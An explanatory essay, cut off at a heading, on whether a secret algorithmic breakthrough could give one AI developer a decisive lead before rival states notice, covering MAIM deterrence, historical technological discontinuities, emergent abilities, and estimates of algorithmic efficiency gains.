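# Sudden jumps in AI capability from algorithmic breakthroughs, and whether a rival could respond in time

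## The argument that a rival would see it coming

Companies and, increasingly, states compete to build advanced artificial intelligence. Much thinking about this competition rests on the assumption that a rival will notice a dangerous lead forming early enough to respond. A laboratory that notices in time can redirect its research or hire people who know the new method. A state can also bargain, steal the technology or sabotage the project that threatens it.

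That assumption could fail if there is an algorithmic breakthrough, a new method of building, training or running AI systems that gets much more capability from the same computing power. Suppose one developer finds such a method and keeps it secret. Its data centres look no different from outside, but within weeks its systems improve as much as they otherwise would have in two years. A rival learns of the method only when the results appear, and by then the lead may be too large to close.

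The Chinese company DeepSeek caused a mild surprise in January 2025 when it released R1, a model that had cost considerably less to develop than the leading American ones. Its developers partly credited better algorithms. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, cites a report that senior policymakers from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised, as did many leading AI developers. DeepSeek was behind, so its surprise narrowed an existing lead. The worry is that the developer already in front will make such a discovery.

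The usual reply is that AI has progressed fairly steadily, so a rival that follows the trend will not miss much. This reply combines several claims, any of which could be false even if the others are true.

### Training, compute and the frontier

Developers build today's leading AI systems with deep learning, which trains a network of simple processing units arranged in layers. Each connection between units has a strength, called a weight. During training, the network processes a very large body of text, images or other data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its mistakes. Developers store the finished weights in computer files, so a spy who copies the files has the model.

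Training and running an AI system both take compute, or computing power, which is measured in arithmetic operations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars for compute, data and specialised staff. In May 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, described compute as the most important ingredient of frontier models. Compute requires chips and large buildings, which outside observers can try to count.

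Algorithms determine how much capability a developer gets from its compute. They include the design of the network, the rule that adjusts its weights and the way a finished model works through a question. Two developers with the same compute can therefore end up with systems of very different capability. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, earlier improvements came largely from bigger models and from more data and compute in the initial training, while recent ones have come increasingly from techniques applied after the initial training and from extra compute when a model is used.

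The frontier is the set of the most capable AI systems at a given time, including any that their developers have not released. A rival may therefore be comparing itself with a frontier it cannot fully see.

### Who the rivals are and what they fear

The rivals can be laboratories, but writers on early warning have mostly had the United States and China in mind. Kyle Chan told a US House committee in April 2026 that China's best models lagged behind the American frontier by several months or more. On that estimate, China is the country an American breakthrough would surprise, though the argument applies equally if the roles are reversed.

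The United States and China both want better AI, but it is less clear that they are racing for the same thing. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would perform most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans, and superintelligence would be far more capable. In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. By Chan's account, Chinese policymakers want to spread AI through manufacturing, healthcare and other sectors rather than build AGI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, likewise judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. A government that is not pursuing superintelligence may be slower to notice a rival's progress towards it.

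A rival has to fear a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to prevail over every competitor. The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed the idea at length in *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace's 2014 summary of the relevant chapter, gives his definition as technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. States with nuclear weapons would be hard to overpower, but Wildeford and Delaney (2025), in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, describe a position in which even nuclear-armed adversaries could not mount significant resistance.

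A modest lead might grow that large through intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research with little or no human involvement and each generation speeds up the next. The first developer to reach this stage would speed up while its competitors continued at the old pace. In the historical cases Bostrom considered, leading projects were a few months to a few years ahead of the next. As Grace explains, he expected a faster transition to superintelligence to widen the gap, so a project that started just behind the leader could still be far less capable when the leader reached superintelligence.

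Some researchers doubt that such an advantage is within reach. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who contributed a dissenting note to Grace's summary, calculated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. He thought such a jump conceivable but unlikely. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that nuclear states could protect their deterrents with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. If Christiano and Fearon are right, a rival that gets no warning loses less than Bostrom's account suggests.

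### A deterrence proposal that depends on warning

The best-known proposal that depends on timely warning is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang put forward in their 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*. Under MAIM, states deter each other from racing to superintelligence by threatening to disable such projects with cyberattacks or, as an escalation, physical strikes on data centres. Wildeford and Delaney lay out the reasoning for a case in which the United States is ahead. Superintelligence would bring world domination, so China would rather risk war than let the United States build it alone. The United States would rather slow down than fight China, so both would hold back and remain at peace.

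The name recalls the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, but a state practising MAIM has to act before its rival succeeds, so it must find out what the rival is doing while the project is still worth disabling. A research programme gives no sign as unmistakable as incoming missiles, which a state can see in time to react.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics of MAIM, names intelligence recursion as an activity that should trigger sabotage. One critic had objected that a recursion might finish in days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which would give rivals "plenty of time to disrupt" it. Here MAIM's proponents state the early-warning assumption themselves, and critics dispute it along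 with other parts of the proposal. Arnold, in AI Frontiers, argues that MAIM needs a detectable window of progress, and that a rapid breakthrough could make that window too short for anyone to use.

### Steady progress as the answer to surprise

Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, reviewed the debate over MAIM in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (December 2025). He raises the question of surprise when discussing the claim that China will expect to be almost wholly disempowered if the United States alone develops superintelligence. China can expect this only if it can see where American AI is heading.

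One argument that a rival would have warning rests on the speed of takeoff, the passage from AI that roughly matches people to AI that far exceeds them. A takeoff lasting months to years would be very fast by historical standards, but Delaney thinks it would probably still give China time to notice the trend and respond, especially in the early stages, as developers hand over more of their research to AI. He acknowledges that an unexpected jump in capabilities, for example from a large algorithmic breakthrough, might catch China unawares. His only reply is that "this would be surprising given the baseline trends of fairly steady progress."

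The answer addresses how likely a jump is but not how much harm one would do, which a government planning for its own survival also has to consider. Delaney gives a probability of about 70 per cent to the wider claim that China will expect disempowerment. That figure also reflects other doubts, such as whether the Chinese establishment will take talk of decisive advantages seriously.

Delaney adds that China may not see a takeoff coming if it is too fast, but that if it is too slow, China will stay close behind and the United States may never get a decisive advantage. He says the gap in capabilities matters because there is no fixed threshold that a country wins by crossing a week early. Early warning is therefore both available and useful only when takeoff happens at an intermediate speed.

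This is because faster progress both enlarges a lead and shortens the time to respond to it. At today's pace, a follower that stays six months behind lacks six months' worth of progress. If the pace rises fivefold, it lacks thirty months' worth at today's rate and has a fifth as long to react to each stage. At some speed between those two the lead becomes dangerous, and at some speed the follower has too little time to respond. Delaney's middle ground exists if the lead becomes dangerous at the lower of these speeds.

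A breakthrough complicates the tradeoff, which assumes that takeoff has one speed throughout. Progress could be slow enough for months that no rival feels threatened, then produce a large lead in one step, then continue at the old rate. An observer would see a slow takeoff for nearly the whole period and still miss the jump that produced the lead.

### The four premises

Spelled out in full, the case for relying on early warning has four premises:

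1. Progress in AI has been steady.
2. Progress will stay steady through the period that matters, up to the point where a lead could become decisive.
3. Steady progress gives signs that a rival can recognise.
4. The warning window is longer than the response time.

The conclusion is that a rival will notice a dangerous lead in time to act. The warning window in premise 4 is the time between the first sign a rival could recognise and the point at which the leader's advantage can no longer be undone. Response time is what the rival needs to detect a sign, decide what it means and act on it. The premise is therefore an inequality:

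**warning window > detection time + decision time + action time**

Detection time runs from when a recognisable sign first exists until someone on the rival's side notices it. Decision time includes convincing leaders, which may take a while, since Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers without concrete evidence to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Action time depends on the response. A state that has already prepared a cyberattack can move much sooner than one that has to negotiate a treaty or build a competing system. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that intelligence services and cyber commands have every reason to start preparing early.

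Some invented figures illustrate the inequality. Suppose the first recognisable sign appears when the leader is 36 months from an irreversible advantage at the current rate of progress. The rival needs three months to detect the sign, five to decide and four to act, or 12 in all, which leaves two years to spare. If the leader makes a breakthrough worth 24 months of progress just after the sign appears, only 12 months remain and the rival has no margin. If the new method also makes the leader's work harder to read, so that detection takes five months instead of three, the rival acts two months too late.

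A future breakthrough would contradict premise 2, the forecast that progress will stay steady, but not premise 1, which is about the past. Someone who argues from the historical record alone has therefore supported only premise 1, and needs a further reason to think the coming years will resemble past ones.

The breakthrough would also cast doubt on the claim that a rival can recognise the signs. A rival that estimates capability from chips and data centres will underestimate a developer that gets much more out of the same equipment. Even good espionage may not be enough because, as Delaney notes, it is far easier to track a technology's current development than to predict the effects of something unprecedented. A jump also shortens the warning window, as the invented figures illustrate.

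A breakthrough does not defeat the conclusion in every case. If the method leaks within days, a follower with enough compute can adopt it, and the leader may gain almost no advantage over it. If a large jump comes when the leader is still many years from a decisive advantage, a rival may have more time than any plausible response would take. A breakthrough is dangerous when it stays secret and takes its developer most of the remaining way to a decisive advantage.

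### Steady does not mean slow

Premise 4 can also fail without a breakthrough, because progress can be smooth, with each step resembling the last, and still be very fast. In the example above, if the leader's rate of progress triples just after the first sign and then holds steady, the remaining 36 months of work take 12 months, and the rival loses its margin just as it did after the jump.

Continuous progress can still be steep. On his blog, Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander compared it to the face of Everest, which is continuous in that every spot is only slightly higher or lower than the spot a millimetre away, but which nobody would want to ski down. He was discussing a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. Significantly superhuman systems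 follow within another year. The forecast doesn't require a jump, yet a government that spent the first two years arguing over whether the trend was real would have only about two more before those systems arrived.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, drew a stronger conclusion from smooth growth. He argued that several times in the past 300 years the strongest state could have conquered the whole world as it was 30 years earlier. If AI brings change 10 to 100 times faster than the Industrial Revolution did, a lead equivalent to those 30 years would take between three years and about four months to build up. He put the chance that a single project or AI would become able to take a decisive advantage in such a world at 30 per cent or more. Kokotajlo later said that his argument contained a big mistake, so the estimate deserves little weight.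 But the conversion between the two time scales is simple arithmetic, and it applies to any lead that lasts while progress accelerates. A four-month gap that a rival could safely ignore when progress is slow can equal decades of progress at that earlier pace once progress speeds up.

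## What counts as a sudden jump, and how often technologies make them

Testing the claim that AI has progressed steadily requires a definition of unsteady progress. A jump, or discontinuity, is progress on a measure that arrives at once and would have taken much longer at the previous rate. The research group AI Impacts turned this definition into a calculation when it searched the history of technology for precedents for sudden progress in AI.

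### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* compares each new record with the trend before it. A researcher fits a trend to the earlier records, works out what it predicts for the date of the new one, and divides the difference by the old yearly rate:

**jump in years = (new value − value predicted by the old trend) ÷ old rate of progress per year**

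Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. On that trend, it would be at 610 today. If a new machine reaches 800, it is 190 units above the trend, which equals 95 years of progress at the earlier rate.

The researchers treated a trend as a straight line or an exponential unless it was very clearly something else. They called a jump substantial if it was worth at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate, and large if it was worth at least a hundred. They called it robust only if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point unmistakably departed from it. Progress that only returns a measure to its earlier trend does not count as a jump, even if the measure stood still for a century and then caught up all at once.

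Explosives are a historical example of a sudden jump. Grace (2020) reports in *Discontinuous progress in history* that the power of explosives relative to the same weight of TNT rose from about 0.5 to 2 over roughly a thousand years, or one doubling every 500 years. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, reached about 4,500. Going from 2 to 4,500 takes slightly more than 11 doublings, or about 5,600 years at the earlier pace. These figures are rounded, and AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts the jump at around 7,000 years.

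The size of a jump depends heavily on the shape of the earlier trend. If explosives had been improving along a straight line, they were gaining 0.0015 a year, and the atomic bomb came three million years early. The bomb was an enormous jump whichever trend is used, but in other cases the choice matters more. The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any ship before it, which Grace counts as a jump of around 400 years on an exponential trend. Warships of the period had been growing along a steeper, hyperbolic curve, and on that curve the jump shrinks to between 11 and 13 years.

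### Changes of slope and fast trends

A change of slope is a lasting rise in the rate of progress, and it can happen without a jump. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) found that the doubling time of Western European book production fell from 104 years to 43 after the printing press. Its calculations also show a jump at about that time, but it was not much larger than jumps in nearby centuries, when there was no press to explain them.

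Sudden jumps and sharp changes in the rate of progress often come together. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, reports that by 1960 the best explosive was five million times as potent as TNT. Explosive power doubled about every 18 months from 1945 to 1960, whereas doubling had previously taken 500 years. Something similar happened with superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance when cold enough. In 1987 a new compound raised the highest known temperature for superconduction by 140 years' worth of progress, and the rate of improvement rose from 0.41 to 5.7 degrees a year. Grace found a sharp change of rate in 15 trends, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, a rival surprised by a jump should expect the leader to keep moving faster than before.

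A single point above the trend line could be a one-time jump or the start of a faster trend, and at first an observer cannot tell which. AI Impacts usually waited for a second fast step before it revised the trend. A rival that followed the same rule would use up part of its warning window waiting for that second step.

A fast exponential is different again, since its rate of growth never changes. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) describes software for linear programming, a mathematical technique for making the best use of limited resources. The software doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years on the same hardware. Those 19 or more doublings made it several hundred thousand times faster, with no jump along the way. The head of a company that sells such software ran the benchmark and had a reason to show large gains. The curve is smooth partly because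 it combines many problems of varying difficulty, which could hide a jump on one of them.

### Surprise to people who were watching something else

In 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic passenger travel* counts the flight as a jump in crossing speed equal to 351 years of progress at the previous rate. The jump was so large because ships had held the record until then, and anyone who followed only ocean liners would have had no warning of it.

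Someone who followed aircraft would have had plenty of warning that the record for crossing the Atlantic could jump. The Wright brothers' machine of 1903 flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the record average speed of an ocean liner in 1909. Grace points out that if it could have crossed the Atlantic at that speed, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But aircraft got faster for 16 years without affecting the Atlantic record, because none could fly the 1,600 miles. When one finally could, the record rose by all those years of gains in speed at once. She thinks that people who watched rockets improve could likewise have predicted the intercontinental missile, which cut the time for delivering a weapon from Moscow to New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes.

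A measured jump can therefore be foreseeable if it comes from steady progress towards a threshold. Surprise is also weak evidence of a jump. The alarm over DeepSeek's R1 showed that officials and developers had expected something else, but only a comparison with the earlier trend could establish whether capability had jumped.

### When the leap comes from the measure

An invention can be a jump on one measure but not on another. Nuclear weapons were a huge advance in explosive power per kilogram, but not clearly in explosive power per dollar. AI Impacts estimates that in 1946 an additional atomic bomb cost about $16,800 for each ton of TNT it could replace, while TNT had cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920, both in 2014 prices. The evidence on cost is thin, and the bomb figure covers the whole weapon while the TNT figure covers only the explosive.

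AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* puts the first transatlantic telegraph cable, laid in 1858, 2,085 years ahead of trend. It measures the time needed to send 140 characters, a length the researchers say they chose somewhat arbitrarily. The cable took about 16 hours to carry 98 words, so a ship was faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words.

In AI, the main dispute of this kind has been about the "emergent abilities" of large language models, systems trained to predict text. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. It gathered dozens of examples in which scores stayed near chance as models grew and then rose sharply. Models in OpenAI's GPT-3 family, for instance, scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems until training took about 2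 × 10²² operations. Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models.

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the scoring produced most of these leaps. Many tests give credit only for a perfect answer. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and the answer has *L* steps, its chance of a perfect answer is about *p* multiplied by itself *L* times, or *p*ᴸ. The following figures are for an answer of ten steps:

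| Chance of getting each step right | Average number of steps right | Chance of a perfect answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 6 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 7 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 8 | 10.7% |
| 90% | 9 | 34.9% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90.4% |

Accuracy on each step rises evenly, but the chance of a perfect answer barely changes at first and then rises sharply. On a test of 100 questions, the models in the first two rows would probably score zero, and a researcher might conclude that they could not do the task. The formula assumes that mistakes on different steps are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that they are not, but the approximation still gives curves like the published ones.

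"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether abilities that seem to appear suddenly in larger models do so because of how answers are scored. The tests had GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When answers were scored by how much of each was wrong, rather than as entirely right or wrong, performance improved smoothly with model size. When the strict score was kept but more questions were added, even the smallest models did better than chance. The paper also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, and found that over 92 per cent of the emergent abilities claimed there appeared under two scoring rules. One required an exact match, and the other gave full credit if the model rated the correct option most likely and none otherwise.

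Wei and colleagues had already found that, on six of their tasks, the probability that models gave to the right answer was improving while the scores were still flat. They considered strict scoring an incomplete explanation, because leaps also appeared on classification tasks, where the model chooses from a list. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that multiple-choice marking also has a sharp threshold. When they rescored the answers of Google's LaMDA models by the probability given to each option, the leaps disappeared.

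A leap that comes from strict scoring can still matter in practice. A cyberattack that needs ten steps in a row fails if any one of them fails, so its usefulness follows the last column of the table. The smooth figures help a rival only if it can test the individual steps. Most of these curves also plot ability against training compute, not time. They show a sudden change between one model size and the next, but how quickly that change arrives depends on how quickly developers build the larger model.

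### What later work on emergence found

Part of the disagreement was over the meaning of "emergence". *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) found that researchers had used the word both for sudden leaps in accuracy and for any ability that a model was not explicitly trained to have. Only the first meaning is relevant to whether progress is steady.

Some of those leaps remained when researchers changed how they scored the models. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) reports work by Du and colleagues, who compared models by their loss, a measure of how badly they predict text. On certain tasks, ability appeared only when loss fell below a particular level, and "continuous metrics cannot eliminate the observed tipping point."

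Chance also plays a part. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained many copies of the same model on addition, changing only the random settings at the start of training. The copies fell into two groups, one that handled longer sums well and one that did badly. If a small model lands in the weak group by chance and the next size up lands in the strong one, the curve of performance against model size shows a jump. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) followed ten training runs at each of five model sizes and found that abilities appeared abruptly, at unpredictable moments, when a model learned which earlier words to use for a task. Overall loss can fall smoothly while this happens.

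Loss is therefore much easier to forecast than any particular skill, as *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) also found. Advance warning is possible in simple cases. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026), researchers trained 30 small language models and watched for an internal component that a certain ability depends on. The component's formation predicted when the ability would appear, typically about 15 per cent of the training run in advance. In a differently designed language, the same signal gave a false alarm in all ten runs where the ability could not develop, until the researchers combined it with a second condition. The method requires a known precursor and access to the model's internals during training. Developers have that access, but outside rivals usually do not.

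### How often technologies have jumped

AI Impacts looked for jumps in 37 technological trends by one count and 38 by another. Grace reports ten events that clearly brought more than a century of earlier progress at once:

| Event | Measure | Approximate size in years |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern* | Size of ships | 400 |
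| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, First World War | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | Length of span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power by weight | 7,000 |
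| First intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | Speed of delivering a weapon | 500 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Another five events were clearly between ten and a hundred years ahead of the earlier trend. A further 48 were at least ten years ahead of the researchers' best guess at the trend, but the earlier data were too sparse or erratic for that guess to be reliable.

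Large and robust jumps appeared in 32 per cent of the trends. Each trend had an average chance of 0.1 per cent a year of such a jump, or about 1 per cent per decade, yet these jumps accounted for 14 per cent of all the progress made.

AI Impacts describes these figures as a loose upper bound on how often similar trends jump, because its researchers went looking for jumps rather than sampling ordinary technologies. They collected about 90 suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty and searching Google for images of abrupt graphs. They kept the cases for which they could find data and left about 50 uninvestigated. The bound applies only to jumps that pass the ten-year or hundred-year test.

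AI Impacts found that substantial jumps were much more common in product features, such as the size of a ship, than in other measures. The 16 product features averaged 4.6 substantial jumps each, against 0.7 for the other 22 measures. The six trends that tracked how well a product did its main job had only two substantial jumps between them, neither of them large. One explanation is that a feature can jump simply because somebody decides to pay for it. The steamship *Great Eastern* ran at a loss for years, and the Paris Gun, which could shell Paris from 75 miles away, gave up accuracy and payload for range.

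Sudden jumps may be less common in measures that many people are trying to improve. From 1841 to 1909, shipping lines competed for an unofficial prize for the fastest Atlantic crossing, and the record speed mostly rose in small steps, which AI Impacts takes as weak support for this idea. AI developers put enormous effort into overall performance, so on this evidence large jumps in it should be less likely. But nuclear weapons were a large jump that also took enormous effort, and they drew on newly discovered physics. Six trends are too few to rule out a similar jump in AI.

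### How algorithms improve

Most of AI Impacts' cases are physical objects. The closest equivalent for algorithms is Sherry and Thompson's survey, *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (2021). They used 57 textbooks and more than 1,100 research papers to trace 113 families of algorithms, each of which solves one mathematical problem exactly, such as putting a list in order. They counted an algorithm as an improvement if it needed fewer steps in the worst case as the problem grew.

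Just under half of the families had improved little or not at all, while 14 per cent had improved by more than 1,000 per cent a year on average. In most of that 14 per cent, a new method had cut the number of steps from one that grows exponentially with the size of the problem to one that grows as a fixed power of it. For a problem with 50 items, 2⁵⁰ steps is about a million billion, while 50³ is 125,000. Such a change can come quickly. In 1971 Donald Knuth cut the work of building an optimal search tree, a structure for looking up data, from exponential to cubic, and two other researchers improved on his method the same year.

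Sherry and Thompson write that computer hardware got faster smoothly, whereas algorithms "experience large, but infrequent improvements". On average, an algorithm family had 1.44 improvements after its first algorithm, in some cases over many decades. The size of a gain also depends on the size of the problem. For finding the closest match to an item in a collection, better algorithms brought a 15-fold gain with a hundred items and about a four-million-fold gain with a hundred million.

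Algorithms that accept a small error show an even sharper split. Li, Lynch and colleagues (2026) examined 118 problems in *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* and found that approximation brought no noticeable gain in speed for 85 to 90 per cent of them. Several others gained more than 1,000 per cent a year, and very few fell in between. They consider the results relevant to AI because deep learning also produces approximate answers.

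Large algorithmic leaps are therefore normal for individual problems. AI as a whole may not leap in the same way, because a language model has many skills and jumps in separate skills can average out to steady overall progress, as happened in linear programming. A method that greatly improved nearly every skill at once would still produce an overall jump.

### The size of jump that matters to a rival

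AI Impacts chose its cutoffs to find dramatic events in history. How much improvement ten years of progress represents varies widely between fields. It is 1.4 per cent for explosives at their old pace of one doubling every 500 years, and about 600-fold for linear programming software. An advance that made that software 100 times faster overnight would equal about seven years of progress, so it would fall short of the ten-year cutoff.

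The AI trends in the study include smaller departures of this kind. AI Impacts records no jump in computer chess between 1984 and 2018, but one point in 2008 was four years ahead of the trend. Grace calls that point eye-catching because the trend is otherwise so smooth. She lists the distribution of smaller steps as a question still to be studied. A rival therefore cannot use the rate of 0.1 per cent a year to estimate how often to expect a jump of one year or four.

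How large a jump must be to endanger a rival depends on how quickly the rival can respond. A jump is dangerous if the leader would then gain an advantage that nobody could undo before the rival could respond. If the leader is a year of ordinary progress from that advantage, a jump worth one year leaves the rival no time, even though AI Impacts' test requires a jump worth ten years.

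## How a better algorithm raises an AI system's capability at a stroke

To judge how dangerous a new algorithm is, a rival needs to know how many years of ordinary progress it is worth. Researchers estimate this by working out how much extra compute would have brought the same improvement, and then how long developers would have taken to build up that much compute.

### Measuring a method in compute

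The compute-equivalent gain of a method is the factor by which a developer would have to multiply its compute to get the same improvement without the method. If the old way of training needs 100 units of compute to reach a certain level of performance and the new way needs 20, the gain is five.

Some methods save the same proportion at every scale, while others save more as compute grows. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, allow for both by treating the gain as a function of compute. Call the old method A, the new one A′ and the gain *f*. Then, for any amount of compute *C*:

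**A′ with compute *C* ÷ *f*(*C*) performs as well as A with compute *C***

If *f*(*C*) is five everywhere, a cheap experiment on a small model shows how much the method would help the largest developers. But if *f*(*C*) rises with *C*, the method is a scale-dependent improvement, and the same experiment understates how much it would help them. The gain can be infinite at some levels of performance, because the old method has stopped improving and could not reach them with any amount of compute.

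### From compute to years

Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate that the compute behind notable AI models has grown 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, a gain converts into time as follows:

**years of compute growth = log(gain) ÷ log(4.1)**

A tenfold gain therefore equals about 1.6 years of compute growth. But algorithms were also improving. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given performance about every eight months, which is like having 2.8 times as much compute each year. Together, the two trends increase effective compute about 11.6-fold a year, and at that pace a tenfold gain equals only 11 months of progress.

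| Compute-equivalent gain | Years of compute growth alone | Years of compute growth and algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 3.3 | 1.9 |
| 1,000 | 4.9 | 2.8 |

The size of the jump also depends on how fast compute is growing when the breakthrough comes. If frontier compute only doubled each year, a tenfold gain from a better algorithm would equal 3.3 years of compute growth. A slowdown in chip building would therefore make the same discovery a bigger jump.

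### The 22,000-fold estimate

Ho and colleagues reached their eight-month figure by comparing how well 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text from Wikipedia and the Penn Treebank, an older collection of writing. They fitted a formula in which a model's loss depends on its size, training data and year of publication. The year stands in for better algorithms, because if a newer model beats an older one of the same size trained on the same amount of data, something else must explain the improvement.

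If the trend held from 2014 to 2023, algorithmic efficiency rose about 22,000-fold, while physical compute grew roughly a million-fold. Ho and colleagues called the 22,000 figure a naive extrapolation. They could not directly observe a gain of even 10,000-fold anywhere in their data, and the 95 per cent range for the halving time was about 5 to 14 months.

Their formula also assumed that algorithms improve along a smooth exponential, so the smoothness of their curve is no evidence that algorithms improve steadily. They warned that the formula could not give reliable figures for short periods or single innovations. When they allowed the pace to change once, at the start of 2017, it was clearly faster afterwards than before, but they found little difference when they put the change in other years.

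Later estimates gathered in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* vary widely, with error bars stretching from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Its author, who had worked on the 2024 paper, gives a best guess of about tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent range from 2 to 50, including gains from better data and from training after the initial stage. He also concedes that a critic, Parker Whitfill, may have undermined the 2024 estimate, which treats all laboratories as equally skilled at any given time. Whitfill argues that correcting this could reduce the growth rate to as little as a ninth of the estimate.

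### Taking a Transformer apart

Gundlach and colleagues tried to find the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain. They ran ablations on a small Transformer, the type of network that Google researchers introduced in 2017 and that nearly all leading language models have used since. The model had 3.6 million weights, which is tiny by current standards. In each ablation, they replaced one modern component with an older version and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

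Most of the components contributed little. The largest gain, 1.87-fold, came from changing where and how the network rescales its internal signals to keep them at a manageable size. A newer rule for adjusting the weights gave a 1.67-fold gain, a better way of encoding word order 1.44-fold, and a newer formula inside each unit 1.17-fold. Different schedules for slowing the weight adjustments during training changed the result by less than 5 per cent.

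The gains also overlapped. If the effects of four of the changes had multiplied, the combined gain would have been 3.55 times, but the measured gain was 1.33 times. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine may do worse there than in the Model T because the other parts do not suit it, so judging engines this way would overrate the modern one. Altogether, the modern Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM, the leading type of language network before 2017. Even including other researchers' estimates for inventions the team did not test, the total gain stayed below 100 times.

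The team argues that the missing gains appear only at larger scale. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) processes a text one word at a time and carries a running summary forward, whereas a Transformer compares the words in a passage directly with one another. The team trained both at a range of sizes, up to 29 million weights for the Transformer. The Transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold as the models improved. If both trends continue unchanged, the advantage reaches 77-fold at 2017 compute levels and 352-fold at 2023 levels.

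The gain grows with compute because the two designs improve at different rates. In both, the part of the loss that training can remove falls as a fixed power of compute. The team measured the exponent as −0.067 for the LSTM and −0.093 for the Transformer. Setting the two losses equal shows that the gain grows as compute to the power 1 − 0.067/0.093, or about 0.28, so each tenfold increase in compute nearly doubles it.

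A second scale-dependent improvement was a rule for dividing compute between model size and training data. In 2020, OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan recommended using most of any increase in compute to enlarge the model. In 2022, DeepMind researchers found that size and data should grow about equally, and they trained a model called Chinchilla that way. Given ten times the compute, a developer following Kaplan's rule would make its model 5.4 times as large and use 1.9 times as much data. Under the Chinchilla rule, both would grow about 3.2-fold. The two rules perform about equally well at the scale of Kaplan's experiments, but the Chinchilla rule performs better at larger scales.

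Gundlach and colleagues combine these results into a total gain at 2023 compute levels:

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain | Share of the total in log terms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to the Chinchilla rule | 3.7 | 16% |
| All scale-independent changes | 2.6 | 12% |
| Together | about 3,360 | 100% |

The shares are calculated using logarithms because the gains multiply. Ho and colleagues' figure of 22,000 is about 6.5 times this total. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, many small inventions or errors in their own extrapolation could explain the difference.

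By this accounting, one abrupt invention followed by regular purchases of chips can look like a steady improvement in algorithmic efficiency. Suppose developers adopted the Transformer in 2017, invented nothing afterwards and bought more compute every year. Their algorithms would seem to improve every year when compared with the LSTM, because the Transformer's advantage grows with compute, but not when compared with the 2017 Transformer. Gundlach and colleagues find this pattern in mixture-of-experts models, which are Transformers that use only part of the network for each word. The efficiency of these models appears to grow by 63 per cent a year relative to LSTMs and not at all relative to ordinary Transformers.

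### How far small experiments can be trusted

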